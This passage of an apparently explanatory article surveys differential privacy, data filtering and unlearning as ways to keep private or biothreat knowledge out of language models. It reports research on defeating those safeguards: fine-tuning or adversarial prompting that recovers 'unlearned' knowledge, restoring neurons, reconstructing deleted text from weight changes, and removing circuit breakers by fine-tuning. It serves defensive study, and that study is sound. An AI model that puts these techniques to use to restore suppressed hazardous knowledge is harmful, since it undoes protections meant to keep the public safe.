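3. Average the clipped gradients, add random noise to every number in the result, and use this noisy average to update the weights.
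4. Keep account of the privacy spent. Every step can reveal a little about the examples in its batch, so the total ε grows as training continues.

For a batch of B examples with gradients g₁ to g_B, the update therefore uses

g̃ = (1/B) × [clip(g₁) + … + clip(g_B)] + noise

Clipping limits how much one example can contribute, and the noise hides whether it contributed. In practice, developers choose ε first, then use accounting software to calculate how much noise they need.

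Choosing each batch at random reduces the noise required, because any given example is absent from most batches. VaultGemma's training data contain about 12.7 billion sequences, and an average batch contained 517,989 of them. Each sequence therefore had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of being in any one batch, and appeared in about four of the 100,000 batches on average. The privacy accounting covers these repeat uses.

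### No detected memorization, but much weaker performance

Google ran the usual 50-token test for discoverable memorization on about a million samples from VaultGemma's training data. The test counted both exact matches and continuations with edits to no more than 10% of the tokens. VaultGemma had no detectable memorization of either kind, while the earlier and later Gemma models in the comparison, which were trained without differential privacy, all had some.

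The model is much less capable than a recent model of the same size, as these scores from the *VaultGemma* report show:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

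Sinha and McKenna (2025) report in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that it is about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. Differential privacy may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe. A cleaner test would compare VaultGemma with a non-private model trained in otherwise the same way, but Google reports no such model.

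### Larger batches and more computing power

The noise does less damage in a large batch because the developer divides it by the number of examples. In VaultGemma's training, the noise in each update had a length of about 0.04 across the billion weights, compared with at most 1 for the average clipped gradient. With the same noise before division and a batch of only 1,000 sequences, the length would have been about 19, which would have obscured almost everything the model could learn from that batch.

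McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, worked out how best to allocate a fixed amount of computation when training with differential privacy. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels, then fitted a function that predicts a model's error from its size, the number of training steps and the noise left after averaging over the batch.

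"Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models" reports that private training favors much smaller models and much larger batches than non-private training. For a training run of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for the best non-private one. The usual rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, but for private training with ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio is usually between 1,000 and 100,000. VaultGemma's batches add up to about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter.

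More computation helps only up to a point. For a dataset with one sequence from each of 100 million people and an ε of 1, McKenna and colleagues found that performance levels off at about 10²⁰ operations, where the best model has only 114 million parameters. To do much better, a developer would need data from more people or a weaker privacy guarantee (a higher ε). The researchers suggest that training a billion-parameter model well might take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

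VaultGemma reached its size with an ε of 2 partly because its privacy guarantee covers individual sequences of text instead of people, which gave Google billions of records. The scaling laws come from a different kind of language model, which fills in masked words, but Google adapted them for VaultGemma and predicted its final training error to within 1%.

Private training is also awkward to run on large models. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026), using DP-SGD to train a 3-billion-parameter model on human preferences took six times as long as ordinary training. Even with a loose ε of 16, the private model picked the preferred answer 55% of the time, compared with 64% for the non-private one. The paper also points out that developers usually split a large model and its gradients across many chips, which conflicts with clipping each example's gradient as a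 whole. VaultGemma avoided this problem because it was small enough for Google to put a full copy on each chip. Clipping also takes extra memory. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by estimating each gradient's length instead of calculating it exactly.

These obstacles may explain why no larger privately pretrained language model seems to have followed VaultGemma. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) still presented VaultGemma as the evidence that differential privacy works at production scale.

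### Secrets that appear more than once

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence at a time. If the same secret appears in several sequences, each can raise the chance of a leak, and the limits multiply. For a secret in k sequences, ignoring δ, the probability of an outcome can grow by a factor of up to

(e^ε)ᵏ = e^(kε)

The table shows what this means with an ε of 2 for the birth date that could be any of 25,000 days.

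| Sequences containing the birth date | Largest possible factor | Limit on the chance of extraction in one guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 55 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 403 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 22,026 | 88% |
| 10 | about 485 million | none |

With ten copies, the guarantee no longer protects a birth date, or a phone number whose area code the attacker knows. A long random password is harder to guess, so it stays protected for slightly more copies, but δ also grows with the number of copies and soon becomes too large for the guarantee to protect the password either.

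Che and colleagues show that multiplying ε by the number of copies somewhat overstates the risk of counterfactual memorization, which is the difference between a model's score on a document when it trained on that document and when it didn't. With an ε of 2, the exact limit they calculated is 0.76 for one copy, 0.86 for two and 0.99995 for ten, where 1 means no limit. Even the exact limit therefore guarantees almost no protection for a secret with ten copies. The single-copy limit is also higher than the 0.58 that Zhang and colleagues measured for a soup recipe in models trained without privacy protection, although private training may in practice keep memorization far below the limit.

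A secret that appears only once in the original data can end up in several of VaultGemma's training sequences. Google sampled documents from its better sources more often, up to seven times, and counted each sequence as a separate record. With seven copies, the guarantee allows the secret to change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to about 1.2 million. Private training therefore still needs deduplication, and any near copies that deduplication misses weaken the guarantee further.

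In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on repeated text. They argue that Google's random samples consisted mostly of passages that appear only once, which models rarely reproduce anyway, so they used 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile. In the same kind of test, VaultGemma completed 7.6% of the passages exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's share rose to 9.8%.

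At least some of this is real memorization. In one case, the model received the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of characters that looks random, and supplied the second half. Differential privacy may still have helped, since VaultGemma completed about 30% fewer passages than the other two models. However, one of those models is twice its size, and the other had different training data. Google has not released its data, so outsiders cannot check how many copies of each passage VaultGemma trained on.

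Diwan and colleagues also asked VaultGemma for contact details 200 times and confirmed that two of the answers contained real people's information. This is weak evidence of a leak, as they acknowledge, because they could not check whether the details were in the training data. Their prompts combined six templates with ten common first names, and the model always took the most likely token, so the 200 requests could produce at most 60 different answers.

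Even when the formal guarantee is lost, a model may not reveal a secret. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on data that included email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They prompted each model with the text preceding a detail. Without differential privacy, Gemma 2 2B supplied 88% of the details that had ten copies. With an ε of 5, none of the four models revealed any detail in 9,600 attempts. This included details with 50 copies, for which the largest possible factor under the formal guarantee is a number with 109 digits.

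The private models also learned much less of everything else. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 79% to 47% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 87% to 74% for Gemma 2 2B. Some of this loss was probably avoidable, because Noor and colleagues used batches of 64 examples, which is very small for private training. Clipping without noise kept the models accurate but did not reliably stop leaks. Llama still revealed every detail that appeared 50 times in the training data.

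One of the four models was VaultGemma itself, which revealed 46% of the details with 50 copies when the team fine-tuned it without differential privacy. Its privacy guarantee covers only Google's pretraining data, so anyone who fine-tunes it on private data has to protect that data separately.

### Why dangerous knowledge remains

Differential privacy allows a model to learn knowledge that appears in many documents. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that appeared in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that appeared in many. The guarantee therefore permits a model to learn all the dangerous knowledge that is spread over many papers and textbooks, because removing any one paper would make little difference to what the model learns. The same applies to a habit of insulting people, which a model could pick up from millions of forum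 posts.

Training with differential privacy could prevent a model from learning a dangerous detail that appears in only one document. It could also make the model less dangerous by making it less capable in general, but the model would then know less ordinary medicine too, because a developer cannot set ε to suppress virology without also suppressing cardiology.

### More false statements

A model that has not learned a fact may make one up. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that training with differential privacy makes this more common. They fine-tuned GPT-J, whose original training data end in 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that were mostly too recent to appear in the original data. They then had the model write articles from the titles alone. An automated method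 split these articles into individual claims and checked them against the real ones.

On the AI topics, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with an ε of 16 and 31.6% with an ε of 8. The original model, which had not seen the articles, scored 32.9%, so training on them at the stricter setting gave no benefit. The differences are small, and the one between ordinary fine-tuning and an ε of 16 was not statistically significant on these topics. Human raters saw a larger effect, finding support in the source for 54% of claims in the better articles after ordinary fine-tuning but only 32% after private training with an ε of 16.

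VaultGemma also made more false claims than similar models. On science topics, 39.5% of its claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on the same mix of data. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, scored 39.1%, even though the articles were all written after 2020. On AI topics, however, VaultGemma scored 43.2% and GPT-2 XL scored 27.7%, so VaultGemma had learned some newer facts.

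Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise is responsible because it flattens a model's predictions. After private fine-tuning, GPT-J spread its probability over more possible next tokens, which makes wrong names and dates more likely. In a separate experiment, they trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. That threshold would not apply to a model trained on far more data, since VaultGemma has an ε of 2 and still answers some trivia questions.

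The trade-off is hard to avoid because useful facts can be as rare in the training data as private ones. A stranger's address and the side effects of an uncommon drug may each appear in only a few documents, and DP-SGD limits the influence of both.

### Compared with filtering

To filter data, a developer must describe or list what to remove. Differential privacy doesn't require this, so it can protect a medical detail that no tagger would recognize. But the developer still has to decide what counts as one record and find the secrets that appear in several records, including near copies. Shilov and colleagues estimated that there can be thousands of near copies even after deduplication.

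If a filter removes every copy of a secret, it gives stronger protection than differential privacy can. The differential privacy formula compares a model trained on a record with one trained without it, and perfect filtering produces the second model. But filtering gives no guarantee for a secret it misses, whereas differential privacy gives every sequence the same limited protection, including sequences that nobody knew were sensitive. The two methods can be combined, as in VaultGemma, whose data Google put through the filters it had used for Gemma 2, including one for certain personal information.

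Filtering usually has much smaller drawbacks than differential privacy. It takes little computation compared with training, and the knowledge it removes is mostly related to what it targets, whereas VaultGemma lost ability on every benchmark in the table. The difference can be smaller in fine-tuning, where Lukas and colleagues found that the two methods worsened a model's predictions by about the same amount. Differential privacy may suit fine-tuning on hospital records better than pretraining on the web, because nearly every record is sensitive and the hospital knows which records belong to which patient. The hospital can then treat all of one patient's records as a single unit, so that repeated mentions of a diagnosis across them do not weaken the privacy guarantee.

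## Unlearning after training

Developers must apply filtering and differential privacy before or during training, but some problems appear only afterwards. A person may ask a company to delete a home address, or testers may discover that a finished model can provide too much information about pathogens. The developer could remove the material and train again from the start, but pretraining is far too expensive to repeat for every request. Unlearning is meant to achieve the same result by adjusting the existing model.

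### A model that never saw the data

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, write the aim as a formula. If θ stands for the trained model's weights, D for the training data, F for the part to be forgotten and A for the training procedure, then

Unlearn(θ, F) ≈ A(D without F)

The right-hand side is a model retrained on everything except F. This model is the reference because nothing in it can have come from the deleted records. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, call this retraining exact unlearning. Exact unlearning takes almost no computation for something as simple as a sum, where a number can be deleted by subtracting it. There is no such shortcut for a language model, because each record's influence is spread across billions of weights and also affects what the model learns from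 later records.

Even the reference model, which is retrained without the unwanted text, may still produce that text if near copies remain in the training data, as in Liu and colleagues' deletion experiment. Unlearning that matched retraining perfectly would have the same flaw.

Practical methods approximate retraining with a short round of fine-tuning that pursues two goals at once:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

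The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget domain, and the retain loss rises if the model changes outside that domain. The number λ sets the balance between the two losses.

### Gradient ascent

The oldest of the three main methods runs training backwards. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Gradient ascent moves the weights the other way on the unwanted text:

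θ_new = θ + η × ∇L(F)

Here ∇L(F) is the gradient of the loss on the unwanted text and η is the step size.

This loss has no upper limit. It is 4.6 when p is 1% and 13.8 when p is one in a million, so the method keeps lowering p long after the model has stopped producing the text, which damages other abilities. Developers therefore stop early or add a retain loss. A later variant, negative preference optimization (NPO), compares the model's probability for the unwanted text with the original model's and makes smaller updates as the model's probability falls.

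Gradient ascent tries to make a model unlearn by running training backwards. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), concludes that this sends the model down a new path instead of retracing the original one, and leaves most of its internal representations intact. The method penalizes only the output, and a model can make an output unlikely without losing the information behind it.

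### Scrambling and redirecting activations

The other two methods act on activations, the numbers that a model computes in each of its layers as it processes text. Nathaniel Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) in *The WMDP Benchmark*, together with a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. RMU picks one layer and trains the model on the loss

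‖h_new(f) − c × u‖² + α × ‖h_new(r) − h_old(r)‖²

In this formula, h_old and h_new are the layer's activations before and after the change, f is text from the forget domain and r is ordinary text. The vector u points in a random direction, and c scales it up. The first term pulls the activations for every dangerous text toward the same meaningless vector, so the later layers get no useful information from them. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. In Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only one point.

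Circuit breaking, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, has no fixed target. It penalizes new activations only to the extent that they still point the same way as the old ones:

redirect loss = max(0, cos(h_new, h_old))

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If the old activation were (3, 4), a new activation of (4, −3) would bring the loss to zero. A second term again protects ordinary text. Zou and colleagues designed the method to interrupt a model that has begun to produce harmful output, a more modest goal than erasing what it knows. Researchers also use it against dangerous knowledge, and *Deep Ignorance* compares it with filtering.

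### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

A model that scores poorly on a test after unlearning may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped expressing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, distinguish the two by fine-tuning the model on some of the unlearned facts and testing it on the rest. For example, if a developer makes a model unlearn the years of 100 unrelated events, an attacker who knows 80 of them can fine-tune the model on those and then ask for the other 20. If the model answers correctly, those 20 years must have still been in its weights, because the other 80 don't help in guessing them. For facts that models had learned in pretraining, Deeb and Roger recovered 88% of the accuracy from before unlearning.

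Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested RMU in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subject restored most of the model's ability to answer questions about it. Those examples could not have taught the model the subject, so RMU had mostly blocked access to knowledge the model still had.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied the same amount of fine-tuning to unlearned versions of four models. This attack restored the most accuracy on the unwanted subject where unlearning had seemed most effective. RMU and one other method had brought Zephyr's accuracy on the subject close to chance, and the attack raised it by about 28 and 27 percentage points, respectively. Versions that unlearning had barely changed gained almost nothing, which suggests that the attack was not simply teaching the subject.

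Multiple-choice scores can exaggerate such recoveries, though, because a model can pick the right letter without reasoning that would help someone build a weapon. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a LessWrong post, reports that fine-tuning six unlearned models on school mathematics problems raised the accuracy of five on the WMDP questions. But when the investigators read the models' answers, only 40–47% of the recovered ones looked genuine, and the rest contradicted themselves or degenerated into nonsense.

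### How models hide an answer

Scores can also understate how much knowledge a model retains. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide that knowledge. The figures here come from a Chinese news report on their work, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

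In the usual test, a model chooses A, B, C or D, and some of the 23 models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters and compared the probability each model gave to the text of each answer. On questions the models had answered correctly before unlearning, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first most of the time.

Researchers found two main mechanisms by which unlearning methods suppress knowledge. In the first, text about cybersecurity triggers a disruption in the model's internal calculations, much as RMU's random vector is meant to do. The methods with the best scores on the usual test worked this way, which may be why the TRIAGE evaluation found that the most suppressed knowledge could be recovered after the most impressive methods. In the second, which gradient ascent and NPO use, the right answer seems to form partway through the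 model's layers, and the last few layers suppress it. In several cases, restoring a few dozen of a model's about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the suppressed answers.

The nine other models failed this test, so they may have lost more of the knowledge, or may retain it in a form the test does not detect.

### The Microsoft and Massachusetts study

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, used only prompts, without fine-tuning or access to the weights. Microsoft Research highlighted the study on 30 November 2026 in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*.

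The team used TOFU, which contains invented biographies of 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on all 200, then applied four unlearning methods to make it forget two of the authors. Besides RMU and NPO, they tried SimNPO, a simpler form of NPO, and AltPO, which also rewards the model for plausible alternative answers. Forget Quality, the standard measure of success on TOFU, compares the model's behavior on the forgotten questions with the behavior of a model that was not trained on those authors. Values near 1 mean that a statistical test can't distinguish the two.

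A second language model then wrote prompts to draw out the facts, using eight styles for each of the 40 questions, and revised the prompts that failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success.

| Method | Forget Quality | Attacks counted as successful |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
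| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

By this count, unlearning hardly helped. Some of the recovered answers are convincing. One model output the name of the literary prize an invented author had won, and another reproduced almost word for word how the professions of an author's parents had shaped the author's style.

But the percentages are probably too high. When one of the researchers checked ten responses without seeing the scores, the judge had counted seven as leaks, two of them wrongly. In one of those two, the model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist when they were a florist and a game developer, and the judge still gave it 0.739. The judge also missed one real leak. Other answers are easy to guess. The paper's main example is a model that gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of a writer named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.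 Gupta and colleagues compare the attacked models only with the one from before unlearning, and not with a model that had never seen the two authors. That comparison would show how many "successes" come from guesses and lenient scoring.

Forget Quality may also be unreliable, because a statistical test on only 40 questions can easily miss a real difference. In addition, models learn TOFU's facts through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found signs that unlearning looks more robust on fine-tuned facts than on facts from pretraining. Addresses or lab methods learned in pretraining might therefore be even harder to remove.

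The wording of the question made a large difference. Multiple-choice prompts had the lowest success rates, from 45% to 70%, which fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that a model may fail to choose the right letter while still favoring the right answer. When the team simply translated the questions into seven other languages, only 33 of 1,116 responses (about 3%) counted as leaks. This test used a different measure, based on how much wording a response shared with the true answer, and found no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. It would have missed correct answers if the models replied in those scripts and nobody translated the replies. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that forgetting often carries over between closely related languages but can weaken substantially in others, especially those written in another script.

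### When a deletion gives the data away

Unlearning can also reveal the text it is meant to remove. A model usually has a low loss on text it trained on. After unlearning, the loss on the deleted text jumps, while the loss on text the model never saw stays about as high as before. Anyone who can query the model from both before and after unlearning can look for this jump. If the loss on a medical letter rises from 0.5 to 3.0, for example, the letter was probably in the deleted data.

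Du and colleagues showed that someone with a model's weights from before and after unlearning could reconstruct deleted texts, with over 80% accuracy in some cases. The difference between the two sets of weights shows how unlearning changed them, and an attacker can search for a text that would produce the same change. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because anyone who downloaded the original still has it. If the developer filters the text out before the first training run, there is no earlier version trained on that text to compare.

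Removed data can also be identified from the unlearned model alone. Du and colleagues planted deliberately mislabeled examples, such as an enthusiastic film review marked as negative, for which a model would give the wrong label only if it had trained on them. After unlearning, they could still identify more than 70% of the planted examples as former training data, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. This is a worst case by design, since a model can more easily predict ordinary text without having seen it, which makes that text harder to identify as former training data.

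A related problem with perfect retraining affects people who never asked for a deletion. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a median. Suppose five people's incomes, in thousands, are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and a company publishes the median, 40. Alice, who earns 60, asks the company to delete her record. Four incomes remain, and if the company takes the lower of the two middle values, the new median is 30. By doing what Alice asked, the company has revealed another person's exact income to her.

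An exact median is never very private, so Cohen and colleagues also give an example in which the first answer is harmless. Each person holds a number. The company counts how often each number occurs and publishes how many of these counts leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. An attacker has registered the number 17 under 30 accounts and wants to know whether anyone else holds it. The attacker deletes two accounts, which leaves 28. If nobody else holds 17, the remainder is 1 and the published total stays the same. If one other person does, there are 29 copies, the remainder is 2 and the total goes up by one.

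If the company adds noise to its answers, the attacker needs many such requests. But Cohen and colleagues prove that a company can carry out some tasks once with strong differential privacy, yet retraining after each deletion lets an attacker who controls only a handful of records reconstruct nearly the whole dataset. They built these tasks for the proof, and training a language model is not one of them. The closest evidence from language models is an experiment by Borkar and colleagues, where removing some email addresses and retraining could make a model memorize others.

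### Choosing what to forget

Like filtering, unlearning requires someone to specify what is unwanted. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, point out that most research assumes the developer already has a list of what to remove. But a songwriter who wants a model to stop reproducing a song does not know which documents the model learned the lyrics from. The team searched one training corpus for "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found pieces of it in at least 147 documents. Web text that quotes the song includes a program file and a restaurant review.

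To test what happens when a developer has to build the list of text to unlearn, researchers used ordinary search tools to collect text related to 50 songs or books at a time, then applied the unlearning method SimNPO to it. With one of these tools, the number of passages that models could reproduce fell by 21% for the requested works and 23% for works that nobody had asked to suppress, averaged over six models. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 29% and 51%.

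An overly broad list does a different kind of harm in unlearning than in filtering. Filtering out the restaurant review removes one review from the training data, but training against it also teaches the model to avoid the review's ordinary sentences. Li and colleagues found that the damage can spread to subjects with no obvious connection to the request, because a model may store unrelated people or brands in overlapping patterns of activation. They showed an attacker could exploit this by filing legitimate unlearning requests chosen to damage the model's knowledge of somebody else.

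One advantage of unlearning is that a developer needs only a single copy of a passage to target it directly, while a filter must find every copy. When Jha and colleagues gave the method the exact passages used in the test, the models almost entirely stopped completing them. However, the models still lost many passages from other works, and some still lost general ability.

Unlearning is attractive mainly because it can be used to respond to a request made after training, at a small fraction of the cost of a new run. Whether suppressing the output is enough depends on the harm and on who has access. Shankar and colleagues judge that suppression is generally sufficient for copyrighted text under ordinary prompting. For dangerous knowledge, they think the only meaningful defense is true forgetting, equivalent to retraining without the data, and they found that none of the methods they reviewed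 achieves it. A company that keeps its weights private can also refuse fine-tuning requests and watch for suspicious prompts, but once it releases the weights, it has to rely on the unlearning alone.

### Training a fresh model on the outputs

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Bruce Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make unlearning harder to reverse. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The researchers first trained a model that had the unwanted knowledge to imitate one that had never seen it. This should be close to ideal unlearning, and the two models came to behave alike, but a little fine-tuning quickly brought the knowledge back. When a student with random starting weights learned from the same kind of outputs, the knowledge was much harder to restore. The first model still had the old knowledge in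 its weights, whereas the new student could learn only what the teacher expressed.

Training a student from scratch uses much of the computation that unlearning was meant to save, so Lee and Foote's team also tried starting the student as a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. More noise erases more of the hidden knowledge but requires more training to repair everything else. At the strongest setting, on small language and arithmetic tasks, the result resisted fine-tuning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It took 60–80% of the computation of retraining, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data as wanted or unwanted. A company that already distills its large models into smaller ones could need much less extra computation, because it would only have to unlearn the material in the teacher first.

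## Removing biothreat text from a language model

Unlearning often leaves dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, and a little fine-tuning can make it usable again. If a model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* measures how much protection comes from filtering text related to biological weapons out of the training data.

The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained each model on about 500 billion tokens of web text. The final phase, known as annealing, used 50 billion tokens of a richer mix that included scientific papers. For the filtered models, they used some of the text a second time so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

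### A word list and a classifier

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. To build the list, the researchers had a language model pick out scientific terms from 15,231 papers related to biological threats and then check that each term was relevant. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in those papers rather than in general biology papers. A document with fewer than two of the terms passes without further checks, as about 92% of the web documents did.

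In the second stage, a small classifier scores how likely each remaining document is to concern biological threats. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the web also has lectures, news and exam questions. The team therefore had a language model rewrite some of the papers in those forms, and added web pages that another model had labelled.

Building and running both filtering stages took 0.83% of the computation needed to train one model. About two-thirds of that went into producing examples and labels for the classifier, which need not take more computation for a larger corpus.

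The researchers compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter deleted every document that the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter treated the web documents the same way but used the classifier on the annealing data, where it deleted 4.96% of the documents. The researchers replaced these with flagged documents that the classifier had approved, to keep the amount of science about the same.

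Most of the text that the word list deleted was probably harmless. On a labelled test set in which about a third of the documents were unwanted, the list had 98% recall and 44% precision. Its precision must be far lower on the web, where unwanted documents are rarer. When the team used both stages and deleted only documents that the classifier scored above 0.5, the filter removed 0.94% of the web documents. If the classifier was right, about eight of every nine documents that the word list deleted were harmless. The researchers accepted this because they preferred deleting too much to missing something.

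### Questions that models can answer without reading them

The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP benchmark. Its 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions cover harmless knowledge that is closely related to dangerous knowledge. Researchers can therefore publish work that uses it, but a score is only indirect evidence of how much a model could help someone build a weapon.

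The benchmark also has a serious flaw, because a model that knows nothing about the subject could do well on it. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three language models that saw only the answer options got between 50% and 55% right. A filter that worked perfectly could therefore seem to have failed.

The researchers made two corrected versions. For the first, which they call the robust version, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. The second, the cloze version, does not show the options at all. The model instead calculates how probable each answer is as a continuation of the question, and the answer with the highest average per token counts as its choice:

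score(answer) = (1/n) × Σ log P(wᵢ | question, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Dividing by n, the number of tokens in the answer, keeps short answers from scoring higher just because they have fewer probabilities to multiply. The team removed 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, which left 1,076. Shone and Dunlap used a similar approach to find hidden knowledge in unlearned models.

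The first correction is incomplete, because the paper's figures imply that the best of the three models would still get about 34% of the 868 robust questions right without reading them.

### What the filtered models knew

The table compares the unfiltered model with the two filtered ones. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge, PIQA tests everyday physical common sense, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

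| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| WMDP-Bio, robust version | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze version | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| PIQA | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| LAMBADA | 47.1% | 54.1% | 47.3% |
| HellaSwag | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |

Both filtered models scored close to chance on the cloze version and 9 to 10 points above chance on the robust version. Much of that margin may come from guessing, since a model can score about as well without being given the questions.

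Filtering hardly changed general ability. The weak filter's higher LAMBADA score is probably noise, because the unfiltered model scored 47% in one evaluation and 52% in another. The researchers also checked whether the filter had merely left the model with too little practice at multiple-choice tests. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 practice questions. Both gained about two points on the robust version, so the gap stayed about the same.

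These results may not extend to more capable models, which might infer more from whatever a filter leaves behind. The unfiltered model scored only 43% on the robust version, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size.

The tests of harmless biology covered high-school and college biology but excluded virology and medical genetics because they overlap with WMDP-Bio. Filtering is most likely to damage the model's knowledge of these two subjects, so the finding of no damage does not extend to them.

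The researchers also built the filter from a collection that included the papers the test questions were based on. A developer worried about a real weapon would not have such an exact description of what to remove.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The team attacked the models by fine-tuning them on all 24,453 threat-related papers in the WMDP collection. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, and took around 17 hours on two high-end chips. This was a demanding test because the questions came from the same papers used for fine-tuning.

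The filtered models' scores rose but stayed clearly below the unfiltered model's. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text, failed after a small amount of the same training, and scores returned to the unfiltered level. Earlier safeguards had generally lasted a few hundred steps at most. In the ten comparable studies that *Deep Ignorance* found, the longest attack ran for 3,000 steps with one example per step, while the paper's own attacks used 16 examples per step.

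The difference was even clearer after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The filtered models gained no knowledge of biological threats, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore remove that safeguard by accident. Łucki and colleagues had found the same weakness in RMU.

Circuit breaking compares much better with filtering when the attacker can only write prompts. It did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions, and it was more robust when the prompt included 16 solved examples. Filtering did better on the cloze version and, on average, against a nonsense prefix tuned by an algorithm to draw out correct answers.

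Directly altering the filtered models' internal activations raised their multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount but not their cloze scores, perhaps because it made them better at taking tests without giving them any knowledge. Models with both safeguards resisted the solved examples and the altered activations better than models with filtering alone.

EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance* calls the result resistance to tampering rather than robustness, since nobody expects a filter to withstand unlimited training on good biothreat data. *Deep Ignorance* concedes that anyone able to run 100 training steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. It argues that the shortage of suitable text would probably be the larger obstacle, noting that WMDP cost over $200,000 to make. But that also paid for the test questions, which an attacker would not need.

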